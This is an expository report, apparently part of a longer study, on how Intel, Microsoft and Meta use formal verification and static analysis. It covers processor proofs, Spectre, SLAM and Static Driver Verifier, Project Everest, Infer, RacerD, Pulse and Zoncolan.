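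Fear of another recall led Intel to fund its first proofs, but it later expanded verification to the whole execution cluster because the team could reuse code and methods from earlier processors, going back to the Pentium 4 and before. Kaivola and colleagues say that without such material, verification is likely to fall behind schedule. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Kama, 2021) reports that comprehensive formal verification of the execution cluster had become standard in virtually all Intel Core projects over two decades.

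### A company that relied on testing

Other chip makers' mistakes are also hard to repair, so if that is the main reason for heavy verification, they should verify heavily too. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu describes an exception, a company that relied primarily on testing. He worked there on processor design, verification and testing for seven and a half years and recalls only two bugs that customers found in that time. One was a manufacturing problem that appeared after long use at high temperature. The other was a logical error in the cache, the fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, in sample chips the company had sent to customers.

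Luu argues that testing works better than its critics claim because testing one state also reveals something about similar states. For example, when a test exposes one bug, engineers often discover others while simplifying the test. Kaivola and colleagues at Intel partly agree. They write that coverage-driven testing produces remarkably clean designs if testers carefully choose which situations to test.

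Luu's account is one person's memory of a company he does not name. His figure can't be compared directly with Intel's, because he counts bugs that customers found, while Kaivola and colleagues count bugs that Intel found in its own first chips. Still, a company in the same business apparently achieved very good results with little formal verification. Expensive errors give a company a strong reason to invest in correctness, but it can spend much of that money on tests. Kaivola and colleagues write that where testing and formal verification are both practical, the choice depends on how much risk a company will tolerate.

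### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws in how modern processors handle speculative execution. While a processor waits for data, it predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but running the instructions can leave traces in the cache.

Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a table before reading it. An attacker requests a position outside the table that holds a secret byte with the value 65. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, reads the secret, and uses it to fetch item 65 from a second table. When the check fails, the processor discards both values. But item 65 is still in the cache, so reading it is faster than reading the other 255 items. By timing each read, the attacker learns that the secret is 65.

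Every instruction in this example gives the result its specification requires. A proof that the processor adds, divides and compares correctly would not reveal the leak, because the specification covers results but not timing. The proofs for AWS's cryptographic library have a similar gap. According to McLellan, every modern processor turned out to have the problem, which had existed for 20 years.

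Intel could reduce some of the damage with microcode patches, but it could not remove speculative execution from chips it had sold. Although these flaws could cause serious harm that was hard to reverse, companies did not verify against them in advance. To do so, they would first have had to recognize that such leaks were possible and then state precisely what a processor must not reveal.

Once researchers had described Spectre, Intel could use much of its existing verification software to look for similar leaks. Kama and Kaivola (2021) applied symbolic simulation to the execution cluster and found possible leaks that nobody had known about. However, Spectre also depends on the parts of the processor that predict instructions and store data, which are outside the execution cluster.

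### How Intel's conditions compare with AWS's

| Condition | Intel's arithmetic circuits | AWS's verified software |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A public standard for results, but little documentation for some internal instructions | Public standards for encryption, and a policy language that AWS controls |
| Volume | Every chip of a design repeats its errors | The same code runs across a huge fleet |
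| Reuse | Code and methods carry over to later processors | Proofs stay useful while components and interfaces remain stable |
| Repair | Replacement, or small patches since 1995 | Software updates, often within days |

Arithmetic, like encryption, has most of Dodds's five marks of a specifiable system. But Intel had to do more than copy a standard into a formal language. The written description of its instruction set filled two volumes and sometimes did not define behaviour that older programs depended on. As with AWS's authorization engine, engineers had to specify both the documented behaviour and any undocumented behaviour that customers relied on.

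Intel and AWS differ most in how easily they can repair a mistake. AWS verifies software that it can update in days, so formal methods can be worthwhile even for products that can be patched. Some of AWS's errors nevertheless cause permanent harm. An update can close a security hole, but it can't make a stolen password secret again or restore lost data that has no copy. Many of AWS's most thorough proofs cover encryption, access control and the separation of customers, where mistakes could cause this kind of harm.

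The risk of irreversible harm therefore explains more of what both companies verify than the inability to patch a product does. It does not explain everything, since AWS also used proofs to make RSA faster when slower, well-tested code was available. For a software company, the strength of this incentive to verify depends on how much harm would remain after it fixed a bug. A firm that briefly shows customers the wrong opening hours loses almost nothing once it corrects the page, but fixing a program that has sent a million payments to the wrong accounts does not return the money.

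## Microsoft and the reach of interface rules and verified components

Like AWS, Microsoft can patch its software after release and spread the cost of writing a specification over millions of computers. Its large research division was also building tools to verify software years before AWS's engineers took up formal methods in 2011. But scale and expertise do not seem to have been enough to make formal methods last and spread at Microsoft. Some of its verified components now handle all the traffic in parts of its cloud, but the company has dropped its best-known checker and replaced its researchers' implementation of a central internet protocol with an ordinary one.

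### One rule about locks

A driver is a program that lets Windows control a device such as a printer or a network card. Hardware makers write many of these drivers, and a faulty one can crash the whole computer. Around 2000, Microsoft researchers began work on SLAM, a tool that checks whether a driver follows the rules for calling Windows functions. One rule is that a driver must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. Cook used the same rule in 2026 as an example of what AWS could enforce on AI agents.

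*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes the rule as a small machine with two states, unlocked and locked. Acquiring the lock moves the machine to locked, and releasing it moves the machine back. If the driver acquires a lock it already holds, or releases one it doesn't hold, the machine enters an error state. SLAM attaches this machine to the driver's code and looks for a way to reach the error state.

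Suppose a driver contains these lines:

```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
copy the data;
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

The variable x can have billions of values. SLAM avoids trying them one by one through a method that researchers call counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. SLAM replaces the driver with a simplified program whose variables can only be true or false. At first, the only variable records whether the driver holds the lock. Nothing records x, so the simplified program can go either way at each "if".
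2. A model checker explores every path through the simplified program. It finds one that skips the first line but carries out the third, which releases a lock the driver doesn't hold.
3. SLAM tests whether the real driver could follow this path. That would take a value of x that makes ¬(x > 0) ∧ (x > 0) true. A solver shows that there is none, so this is a false alarm.
4. SLAM adds a true-or-false variable for "x > 0" and checks again. Both "if" lines now depend on the same variable, so the simplified program either acquires and releases the lock or does neither. The model checker finds no error.

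The last check proves that the driver follows the rule for every value of x, because every path through the real driver is also a path through the simplified program. If the solver had found a suitable x in step 3, SLAM would have reported a bug and the path that leads to it.

SLAM can repeat this loop forever, adding variables without reaching an answer, so Microsoft sets a time limit. In one run, its engineers checked 100 drivers against 80 rules, with a 20-minute limit per check. More than 97% of the 8,000 checks gave an answer, and they averaged about 13.5 seconds each. SLAM works best for rules about the order of calls. It cannot handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, and it usually fails on properties that depend on how a program links its data in memory.

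### From research tool to required check

Microsoft built SLAM into a product called Static Driver Verifier (SDV). Windows calls a driver and the driver calls Windows, so the SDV team wrote code that calls the driver as Windows would, along with simple stand-ins for the Windows functions that the driver uses. A stand-in might return either success or failure, so that SDV checks the driver's response to both. These stand-ins are part of the trusted base, because if they behave differently from Windows, SDV can report a false bug or miss a real one.

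A rule applies to every driver that uses the same interface, so Microsoft could write it once and use it for thousands of drivers. At first, writing rules required specialists, and a senior manager said that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules". In 2007 the team wrote guidelines that made writing rules easier. The 2009 release had more than 210 rules. Verification experts wrote 60 of them, and engineers and interns with no background in formal methods wrote or revised the rest.

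Microsoft also controlled the interface. Its engineers wrote the rules while designing a new driver framework, and if they could not express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface. AWS had similar freedom when it designed its policy language.

Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, in *SLAM2*, report that the second version of SLAM reduced false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for drivers written for the older Windows Driver Model (WDM). For the newer Kernel-Mode Driver Framework (KMDF), the rate was under 0.05%. These figures also count checks that gave no answer. The 25.7% appears to be the sum of two percentages with different bases, 19.7% of reported bugs and 6% of all checks, so the separate counts are more informative:

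| Version | WDM: false bug reports | WDM: checks without an answer | KMDF: false bug reports | KMDF: checks without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules, SLAM1 | 31 of 157 | 285 of 4,692 | 75 of 300 | 31 of 3,111 |
| New rules, SLAM1 | 51 of 564 | 123 of 5,727 | 0 of 271 | 2 of 5,202 |
| New rules, SLAM2 | 2 of 512 | 187 of 5,727 | 0 of 271 | 2 of 5,202 |

For KMDF drivers, the new engine, SLAM2, made no difference to these counts. The whole improvement came with better rules and a better model of Windows. For WDM drivers, those changes cut the share of false reports from about 20% to 9%, and SLAM2 cut it further to 0.4%.

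With the same rules, SLAM2 left more WDM checks without a result than SLAM1 did, partly because SLAM1 had passed some drivers without proving them correct. Ball and colleagues found that SLAM1's simplified programs sometimes left out steps that the real driver could take. They believe this explains the 64 checks that SLAM1 passed and SLAM2 could not finish, although they did not investigate each one. In their comparison with Yogi, another Microsoft checker, SLAM2 found 18 real bugs on WDM drivers that Yogi missed, and Yogi found two that SLAM2 missed.

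The SLAM retrospective gives lower accuracy for the same release. It reports that 90% of the bugs SDV found in WDM drivers were real, as were 98% of those it found in drivers using the newer framework. The choice of drivers may explain the difference, since the test suites in the earlier comparison included some drivers with deliberately planted bugs.

These rates were low enough for Microsoft to require a clean result from SDV before it shipped its own drivers with Windows 7. Its engineers ran SDV after all their other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, all of which Microsoft fixed. This is some of the best evidence that formal methods find bugs that other methods miss, because it covers a whole class of products, whereas the DynamoDB bug that Rath found after extensive testing came from a single system. Microsoft had no reliable figures for other companies' drivers.

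### The end of Static Driver Verifier

Microsoft no longer supports SDV. According to *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, Microsoft left it out of the driver development kit for Windows 24H2, and developers who still want it have to download a kit from October 2023. The *SDV Deprecation Announcement* states that the kit's team had supported three code analysis tools for drivers and would now focus on one of them, CodeQL.

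CodeQL turns a program's code into a database that developers can search for known kinds of mistakes. According to Microsoft's *CodeQL and the Static Tools Logo Test*, hardware makers that want Microsoft's certification have to run CodeQL on their drivers and fix every violation on a "Must-Fix" list. Microsoft can therefore require checks on code it does not write. But a clean result from CodeQL means only that its searches found nothing, whereas SLAM tried to prove that a driver followed a rule on every path.

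Microsoft recommends CodeQL because it makes searches simple to write. SDV's rules and stand-ins may have become too expensive to update as Windows changed, or Microsoft may have preferred to maintain a single tool. Without figures for the bugs SDV was still finding, an outsider can't tell whether it was still worth its cost. Because upkeep costs money every year, a tool that finds 270 bugs in one release can still lose its funding later. The articles about AWS mostly describe tools that were in use when the engineers wrote about them, so they provide little evidence of how long such tools last.

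### From Microsoft to AWS

Cook worked on SDV before he founded AWS's automated reasoning group. He co-authored a 2006 paper on SDV and an earlier paper on the refinement step that SLAM used when it stopped making progress. AWS also uses languages that began at Microsoft Research. It wrote its authorization engine in Dafny and the specification of Cedar in Lean.

The two companies' records are therefore not independent tests of whether formal methods are worth using in commercial software, because AWS hired some of the people who had developed the methods elsewhere. AWS's record shows that specialists can repeat their success at a new employer, but it is weaker evidence that a company without such specialists could succeed. AWS's use of TLA+ is more independent, because its engineers adopted it before Cook arrived and learned it themselves.

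Cook's move also allows a rare inside comparison of the two companies. He says customers did not ask for this work at his previous employers, one of which was Microsoft. He has an interest in praising AWS's customers, but his comparison fits the history of SDV, where the demand came more from Microsoft's own engineers than from its customers.

The two companies also chose problems of different difficulty. In both AWS's policy analysis and SDV, the owner of an interface checks what outsiders have written for it. But access policies have no loops or pointers, so solvers can usually reach a definite result quickly. Zelkova almost always returns a result in a fraction of a second, while SDV's checks took many seconds on average and some never finished.

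### Project Everest

SDV checked a few properties of code that other people had written. In 2016 Microsoft Research began Project Everest, a collaboration with the French research institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University, to write new code instead and prove as much as possible about it. The project aimed to produce verified components that could replace existing software for secure web traffic. *Project Everest*, a 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes what the project achieved and what it left unfinished.

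They wrote most of the code in F*, a language for programs with proofs, and delivered it in C:

1. A developer writes a routine in Low*, a part of F* that resembles C, and specifies what the routine must do.
2. F* turns the specification into logical formulas, and the SMT solver Z3 tries to prove them. If Z3 fails, the developer adds intermediate steps to guide it.
3. F* strips out the proofs, and a translator called KaRaMeL turns the remaining program into readable C with comments.
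4. Another organization copies the C files into its own software. Its engineers can read, test and debug them without knowing F*.

Developers can also use F* to write one general routine and produce many versions of it. For example, the general code and proof for the main step of HKDF, a key-derivation method, take about 100 lines, and one more line produces a version for a particular hash function. AWS verified HKDF only for SHA-384.

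HACL*, the project's encryption library, has about 245,000 lines of source and proof, which generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. That is less than two lines of source and proof per line of generated code, compared with about 20 lines of proof per line of C for seL4. The comparison overstates HACL*'s advantage, though, because one general routine can generate several similar C routines. In a related project, 40,000 lines of F* could generate more than three million lines of C.

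Making the verified code fast took much more work. The team's first assembly version of AES-GCM, which protects most secure web traffic, was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. Ahman and colleagues expected few companies to accept slower encryption in return for a proof, so they translated OpenSSL's own code into a form they could verify. One of the researchers spent two days convinced that OpenSSL's code contained an error before proving it correct. The verified version matched or beat OpenSSL's speed.

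The proofs also depend on the tools being correct. The team found 26 errors in F* that could have let someone prove a false statement, and three were still open when the retrospective came out. KaRaMeL had six errors that neither its own checks nor the C compiler caught, though tests of the finished programs revealed them all. One involved adding 1 to 255 in eight bits and halving the result. In Low*, the sum wraps around to 0, so the answer is 0. C first converts the numbers to a larger type, so the sum is 256 and the answer is 128.

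### What others adopted

The project had planned a complete set of software, but adopters mostly chose individual parts:

| Part | Purpose | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Encryption routines in C | About 17 algorithms in Firefox's encryption library, and hash functions in Python |
| EverCrypt | A common interface to verified C and assembly code | One key-exchange method in the Linux kernel's WireGuard, a tool for private networks |
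| EverParse | Generates code that reads incoming data | Azure's virtual networks, and other Microsoft products |
| miTLS | The protocol that sets up secure connections | Early versions of Microsoft's software for QUIC, a newer internet protocol |

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was the first major adopter of HACL*. Its engineers could copy only the files for the algorithms they wanted, whereas most encryption libraries have to be installed whole. Python's developers turned to HACL* after someone discovered a security flaw in their existing hash code. Neither organization had to pay for the original proofs, which supports the argument that shared proofs can benefit organizations that could not afford their own.

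EverParse became more widely useful than the team expected. Its main use is in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where the software that connects virtual machines reads messages from machines that an attacker may control. Engineers describe the format of a message, and EverParse generates C code that accepts only data in that format. The networking engineers needed proof that this code never reads the same data twice, because an attacker could change the data between reads. For example, the code might check that a message's stated length of 10 bytes will fit, then read the length again after the attacker has changed it to 10,000. The researchers extended their proofs to cover this requirement.

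For many of these formats, the behaviour of the old code was the only specification. As with AWS's authorization engine, the team had to recover the rules by reading the code and comparing its results with those of the replacement. They described more than a hundred kinds of messages in about 5,000 lines, from which EverParse produced 30,000 lines of C. The new code slowed traffic by no more than the 2% that Microsoft's product teams allowed, and some of it was faster than the code it replaced. Since 2021 it has checked the outer headers of every message in Azure's virtual networks, and according to Ahman and colleagues it has caused no incidents.

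Microsoft also added EverParse to the Windows build system. When an engineer changes a message format, the build system regenerates and reverifies the C code, so the format description and the code cannot diverge. AWS's directory system had no similar safeguard to keep its model consistent with its code.

### What Project Everest did not finish

The largest gap was in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The team verified the part that encrypts messages once a connection exists, but not its code for the handshake, in which the two computers agree on keys. It had a detailed proof on paper that the handshake design was secure, but never connected this proof to its working code. It also did not attempt to verify HTTPS, the layer above TLS, which had been part of its original plan.

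Ahman and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the range of knowledge the handshake proof required. It drew on the TLS standard, low-level programming, the proof language and the mathematics of cryptography, and no member of the team was an expert in all four. They also tried to prove the security of the C-like code in one step, and in retrospect they think it might have helped to prove the security of a simpler model first and then show that the code matches it. Other researchers have since combined several tools to verify Bert13, a new implementation written in Rust, but they have not reduced the result to a single theorem.

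The work became harder when the pandemic ended the team's twice-yearly meetings and the F* developers turned in 2020 to putting EverParse into Windows. Microsoft used miTLS, with the unverified handshake, in its QUIC software for a time, then switched to Schannel, the standard TLS library in Windows, once Schannel supported the latest version of TLS. The researchers' work on miTLS still had lasting value because it helped uncover several flaws in the draft TLS standard before publication.

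Maintaining the proofs was another burden. A change as small as renaming a variable could stop Z3 from finding a proof it had found before. Partly for this reason, the project stayed on a 2019 version of Z3 for about five years. Updating HACL* to a newer version of F* took nearly a year. Low* was also poorly suited to programs with many pointers, and one team member spent more than six months verifying a library for doubly linked lists, a data structure taught in introductory courses. The researchers developed a better language for such programs, but by then they had written too much in Low* to convert it.

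Some of the project's successful research went unused. EverCrypt can detect which processor it is running on and select the fastest verified code, but outside adopters haven't asked for this, since most already had their own way of doing it. As with AWS, the account of the project comes from its own members, but they are unusually specific about such disappointments.

### A model tied to the code

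Another Microsoft team used a less laborious method. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's work on software behind Azure Confidential Ledger, a service for records that nobody should be able to alter secretly. The team wrote TLA+ models of how the service's computers agree on the records. They then recorded the steps the working C++ program took during tests and used a model checker to see whether the models allowed those steps.

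The work exposed six subtle bugs in the design and the code before they could affect the service. The team added these comparisons to the automatic checks on code changes, so they can reveal when the program and the model begin to differ. Like AWS's PObserve, this method covers only recorded runs. But it requires much less work than a proof like those in Project Everest, and engineers can apply it to an existing program.

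### Control over the code and its deployment

Microsoft shared several of AWS's advantages, including scale, specialists, and interfaces that it owned or that followed public standards. EverParse and miTLS had all of these advantages, and largely the same researchers built both, but Microsoft kept EverParse and replaced miTLS. Scale therefore can't explain the difference.

One likely reason is that the networking engineers helped design EverParse's format language and were responsible for the product that used it. With miTLS, the researchers supplied code to a product team that could switch to an established Windows library. Another likely reason is that a message reader is much easier to specify and prove correct than a complete security protocol.

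Control over the code varied too. AWS writes most of the software it verifies and runs it on its own machines. Microsoft is in the same position with Azure, which uses EverParse and the Confidential Consortium Framework. With Windows drivers, Microsoft could correct its own code but had to rely on other companies to correct theirs, though certification gives it some influence over them. Meta's practice of reporting likely bugs during code review works most easily when the reviewers and programmers work for the same company.

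Mozilla and Python show that an organization does not need AWS's scale to use verified code, as long as someone maintains it and adapts it to the organization's needs. Ahman and colleagues stress that researchers must be willing to do this work and need an employer that supports it for several years. For example, before Python could use HACL*, the researchers had to revise both the code and the proofs to handle running out of memory. Python's developers could use the finished C code without knowing F*, but they would have had to know it well to revise the proofs.

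## Meta and finding bugs without proving their absence

Like AWS, Meta (called Facebook until 2021) operates at large scale and employs specialists, but its code changes constantly and few of its features have a written specification. In 2019 its website ran on more than 100 million lines of code, and its engineers submitted thousands of changes a day. The company releases a feature, watches how people use it and reshapes it. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues write in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that nobody could foresee how hundreds of millions of people would use a new feature, so engineers could hardly specify it in advance.

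Meta's specialists therefore began with rules that apply to every program. A program should not follow a null pointer (a memory address that leads nowhere) or leak memory (reserve it and never give it back). They first checked these rules in Meta's Android and iPhone apps, where mistakes were hard to repair, though less so than at Intel. Meta can correct its website the same day, but phone owners decide when to install an update, and an error in one part of an app often shuts down the whole app.

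### How Infer checks a short function

Infer is a static analysis tool, which means that it examines source code without running it. It came to Meta in 2013, when the company bought the start-up that was developing it. The following made-up C program contains both kinds of error:

```
void set(int *p) {
  *p = 10;
}

void start(int *total) {
  int *r = malloc(sizeof(int));
  set(r);
  set(total);
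}
```

The function `set` writes 10 at the address p. The call to `malloc` reserves memory and returns its address, or returns null if no memory is free.

Infer describes memory in separation logic. In this logic, p ↦ 10 means that p is the address of a memory cell containing 10, and p ↦ – means that the cell may contain anything. The symbol ∗ joins descriptions of cells that do not overlap, so a change to one cell cannot affect the other. Infer analyses the program like this:

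1. It starts with `set`. Writing to p requires a cell at p, so the summary of the function is {p ↦ –} set(p) {p ↦ 10}. The first braces contain what the function needs, and the last contain what it leaves behind.
2. In `start`, if `malloc` succeeds, r ↦ – holds. That is what `set` needs, so r ↦ 10 holds after the first call.
3. The second call needs total ↦ –, but so far Infer has only r ↦ 10. It looks for an A and an F that make this true: r ↦ 10 ∗ A ⊢ total ↦ – ∗ F. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. The solution is A = total ↦ – and F = r ↦ 10.
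4. Infer adds A to the list of things `start` needs from its callers, and carries F forward unchanged.
5. When `start` ends, the cell at r still exists, but nothing records its address any more, so no other function can release it. This is a memory leak.
6. If `malloc` fails, r is null and there is no cell at r. No choice of A can supply one, so the first call to `set` may crash the program.

Step 3 is called bi-abduction because it finds two unknowns at once, what is missing (A) and what is left over (F). Its general form is H ∗ A ⊢ H′ ∗ F, where H is the memory Infer already has and H′ is the memory the next step needs.

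With these summaries, Infer can check a changed function without analysing the whole program again. In 2015 a full analysis of Meta's apps took more than four hours, so Infer ran it nightly and stored the summaries. When an engineer changed a function during the day, Infer analysed only that function and the ones that depend on it, and could comment on the change in about ten minutes. Calcagno and colleagues think that Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which analyses a whole program at once, would be hard to use this way.

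The summaries also let Infer follow an error through many functions. It found one null pointer in OpenSSL at the end of a 61-step path that went five functions deep. At Meta in 2017, more than half of the fixes for null pointers, data races and security flaws involved more than one function, so a tool that analyzed each function separately would have missed those bugs.

### Why Meta gave up soundness

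A checker is sound if it never misses a violation of the kind it claims to rule out. The algorithm behind Infer has a soundness theorem. If the algorithm finds a summary for a function, and the function starts with the memory the summary requires, then the function will not leak memory or follow a null pointer. But the theorem applies to a mathematical model that omits concurrency and some kinds of function call, both common in phone apps. Calcagno and colleagues warn that the theorem does not mean Infer misses no bugs.

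Meta also used Infer to tell engineers about bugs, a purpose the theorem did not cover. The theorem is about proofs that succeed, and a failed proof is weak evidence of a bug. Suppose a program follows a null pointer only if the square of some number is negative. That can never happen, but Infer was weak at arithmetic and might fail to prove it. According to *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022), Infer's developers chose which failed proofs to report using rules of thumb, which they adjusted in response to programmers' feedback.

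Meta abandoned soundness more deliberately with RacerD, the part of Infer that looks for data races. A data race occurs when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, can use the same memory at once and at least one writes to it. The two sales desks that lose a ticket sale have a data race. In early 2016, Meta's specialists began building a tool to prove that programs have no races, expecting a first version to take about two years. Late that year, engineers who were about to split part of the Android News Feed into several threads asked for help. The specialists gave up on proof and built a tool that finds likely races quickly (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, *RacerD*, 2018).

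RacerD summarizes which data each function reads or writes, whether it holds a lock, and whether it runs on the app's main thread. It does not explore the orders in which threads can interleave their steps, which would take more than 3.4 million years for two threads with 40 instructions each, even at a billion orders a second. If one function changes the ticket count while holding a lock and another reads the count without one, RacerD reports a race. If both functions run on the main thread, it reports nothing, because a thread does only one thing at a time. RacerD compares two accesses only if the code refers to the data in the same way, so it can miss a race in which two different names refer to the same memory.

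The developers twice tried to make RacerD miss fewer races, but both attempts raised too many false alarms for Meta to use. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) then proved, in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, that a modified version of RacerD never raises a false alarm under certain assumptions. The main assumption is that whether a program takes a lock does not depend on conditions such as "if the count is above 10", which is usually true of the code behind Meta's features. On a set of test programs, the modified version made 10–57% fewer reports than the original. The theorem does not hold for the original, which Meta was using.

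A small comparison suggests that giving up soundness did less harm than one might expect. Blackshear and colleagues compared RacerD with Chord, an older tool designed to miss no races except those involving a few language features. On a program of about 1,300 lines, Chord made 30 reports, six of them real bugs. RacerD made nine reports, all of them real bugs, including the six Chord found. However, RacerD's own developers ran the comparison and checked every report by hand for only two programs, and nobody had maintained Chord for years.

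In RacerD's first year or so, Meta's programmers resolved more than 2,500 of its reports. Hundreds of fixes changed how the code ran, but hundreds more only added notes about which thread a function runs on. Blackshear and colleagues know of three races that RacerD missed and that reached users, all because of tool errors they have since corrected. There may have been more, since races are hard to notice and reproduce. The split into threads made scrolling in the News Feed more than 5% faster, and one of the engineers said it would not have been "tenable" without Infer. As with AWS's verified RSA code, part of the benefit was that engineers dared to make a risky improvement.

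### Incorrectness logic and Pulse

RacerD's theorem came after the tool. O'Hearn (2020), who worked on both RacerD and Infer, developed incorrectness logic as a general theory of finding bugs. It reverses the usual relation between a program and its summary:

{P} C {Q} means reach(C, P) ⊆ Q

[P] C [Q] means reach(C, P) ⊇ Q

Here reach(C, P) is the set of states in which the program C can finish if it starts in a state described by P. In the ordinary logic of the first line, Q must include all of these states but may include others. In incorrectness logic, Q may omit any of these states but must not include others.

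Suppose a program doubles a whole number. In ordinary logic, "the result is a whole number" is a correct summary even though it includes 7, which the program never produces, so a tool that relied on it could raise a false alarm about 7. In incorrectness logic, that summary is wrong, but "the result is 4 or 10" is correct. A tool that uses this second summary will miss any bug that occurs only when the result is 6, but any bug it finds at 4 or 10 is real. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and incorrectness logic has the same limit. Unlike a test, a single summary can cover many inputs.

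Le and colleagues used this logic to build a tool called Pulse-X, and had to decide which true statements about errors it should report. The function `set` crashes if p is null, but most programmers would blame a caller that passed null. Pulse-X treats such an error as latent, meaning it depends on the caller, and keeps it in the summary without reporting it. It does report the crash in `start`, which is a manifest error because `malloc` can fail whatever the caller does. Le and colleagues proved that, in their model, a manifest error in a complete program either can happen or lies in code that never runs.

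They then ran both tools on an old version of OpenSSL and counted how many of the reported bugs its developers had since fixed:

| | Infer's older analysis | Pulse-X |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 80 | 26 |
| Fixed since | 39 | 19 |
| Fix rate | 49% | 73% |

Only eight of the fixed bugs appear in both columns. Pulse-X wasted less programmer time but found fewer than half as many bugs worth fixing.

Pulse-X made 30 reports on a newer version of OpenSSL. Le and colleagues judged 15 of them to be real bugs, and the maintainers agreed on all 15. One maintainer at first rejected a report, believing that the memory allocation function would stop the program if no memory was left. But OpenSSL had two memory allocation functions with the same name, and the reported code used the one that did not stop the program.

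Ten of the other reports were probably false alarms, despite the theorem, because Pulse-X makes assumptions about what a function does when the function's code is unavailable. Hiding every report that involved such a function would have removed all the false alarms, but also five of the 15 real bugs. The documentation for Meta's own tool, Infer's *Pulse*, describes the same weakness. *Incorrectness Separation Logic*, an earlier paper by Raad, Berdine and colleagues (2020), describes an analysis with "no false positives by construction", but such a guarantee holds only within the mathematical model.

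A company cannot use the summaries from a bug-finding tool such as Pulse as part of a proof that bugs are absent. Pulse's summaries describe what happens in some runs of a program, whereas a summary from Infer's older analysis describes what holds in every run, so neither tool can use the other's summaries. *Outcome Logic* (2024) proposes a common logic that would let both kinds of tool share summaries in many cases.

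### Reports in a list and at code review

At first, Infer analysed Meta's Android code overnight and produced a list of possible bugs. Its developers picked 20 to 30 and assigned them to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, yet the programmers fixed almost none of the bugs. The developers then had Infer comment on each change during code review, when other engineers read the change before it becomes part of the product. The analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same, but programmers fixed more than 70% of the bugs Infer reported.

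The programmers gave two explanations. Someone who receives a list of bugs has to stop other work and refamiliarize themselves with old code, whereas during a review they are already thinking about the code. It is also hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, and that person may even have left the company, while a new bug can usually be fixed by whoever is making the change.

This was not a controlled experiment, because the two sets of bugs differed. The list contained bugs in code that was already in use, and some programmers may have ignored them because they had seen no harm result. At code review, Infer normally reports only bugs that a change introduces. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference came from timing alone, but it does show that accuracy is not enough. Microsoft worked for years to reduce SLAM's false alarms, whereas at Meta the response changed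 completely while the false-alarm rate stayed the same. O'Hearn concludes in *Formal Reasoning* that tools should adapt to how programmers work.

A fix rate is also different from an accuracy rate. Programmers fixed about 50% of RacerD's reports before completing the change. Another of Meta's tools, which finds values that a program stores but never uses, should in theory raise no false alarms, yet its fix rate was only 70%. Programmers may leave a bug for a later change, for example, or find that its cause lies in another team's code. Blackshear and colleagues subtract the 30% of that tool's reports that went unfixed from the 50% of RacerD's that did, and estimate that about 20% of RacerD's reports were false alarms. They say that nobody can know the true rate, because engineers sometimes can't tell whether a race is real even after hours of study.

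### Zoncolan and security flaws

Crashes are a nuisance, but an attacker can exploit a security flaw on purpose. To find such flaws, Meta built Zoncolan, which checks the code of its website. It follows data that an outsider controls and reports when that data can reach a sensitive operation. For example, a page for adding someone to a group might build a web address from a member's ID:

/groups/add_member/ followed by the ID

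If an attacker supplies "../../users/delete_user/" as the ID, each ".." moves up one level, so the address leads to the page that deletes a user's account. Zoncolan can trace the ID from the attacker's request through many functions to the point where the program builds the address.

Zoncolan's developers began with a list of Meta's past serious security bugs and worked out which of them a tool could have found. They accept more false alarms than they would when looking for crashes, because a missed security flaw may do more harm. Security engineers see all the reports, while programmers see only the most reliable kinds during code review. In 2019 Meta reported that Zoncolan had found 43.3% of the severe security bugs the company knew about, more than either manual reviews or the outside researchers Meta pays to report flaws. Those other sources had found about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should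 have found but missed.

The main figures that Meta's engineers have published for these tools are:

| Tool | What it looks for | Bugs fixed | Share of reports acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer, all checks | Crashes, leaks, races and other errors | More than 100,000 from 2014 to 2019 | More than 70% at code review, in an early count |
| RacerD, part of Infer | Data races in Java | More than 2,500 by 2018 | About 50% |
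| Zoncolan | Security and privacy flaws | Thousands by 2019 | About 80% |
| Pulse's null-pointer check, part of Infer | Null pointers | Tens by 2022 | More than 80% |

The last column can't be used to rank the tools, because they find different kinds of bugs and Meta did not count every response in the same way. A Zoncolan report, for example, also counts if a security engineer passes it on to the programmers. The engineers do not say what the tools cost or how much harm the bugs would have done, so these figures, like those for AWS, do not show whether Meta gained more than it spent.

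### What Meta uses now

According to Infer's current manual, Pulse has replaced the bi-abduction analysis that made Infer known, and the next release will remove the older analysis. Pulse and RacerD both run by default. The manual describes the public version, so Meta's internal version may differ. In *Non-termination Proving at Scale*, Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024) used an extended version of Pulse to find places where OpenSSL and other libraries could run forever.

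Meta now also uses language models to write tests for risky code changes just before they enter the product. According to *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), this has stopped severe bugs. A test may fail only because the engineer meant to change the behaviour, so automatic checks filter the results first, which reduces human reviewers' work by 70%. The engineer then only has to say whether the change was intended. These ordinary tests don't involve the logical analysis that Infer performs, but Meta shows engineers the results at the same point in their work.

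### Whether bug-finding is a substitute for proof

Meta's record suggests that bug-finding is the form of formal methods that other organizations can most easily adopt. The rules about memory are the same for every C program, so a new user does not have to write a specification. Bug-finding also brings a benefit from the first bug found, whereas a proof of full correctness requires a large investment before it brings any, which is partly why Galois's clients turned such proofs down. O'Hearn hopes for "pay as you go" verification, in which each bit of extra effort brings a measurable return, but he writes that the techniques for it are still lacking, especially for full correctness.

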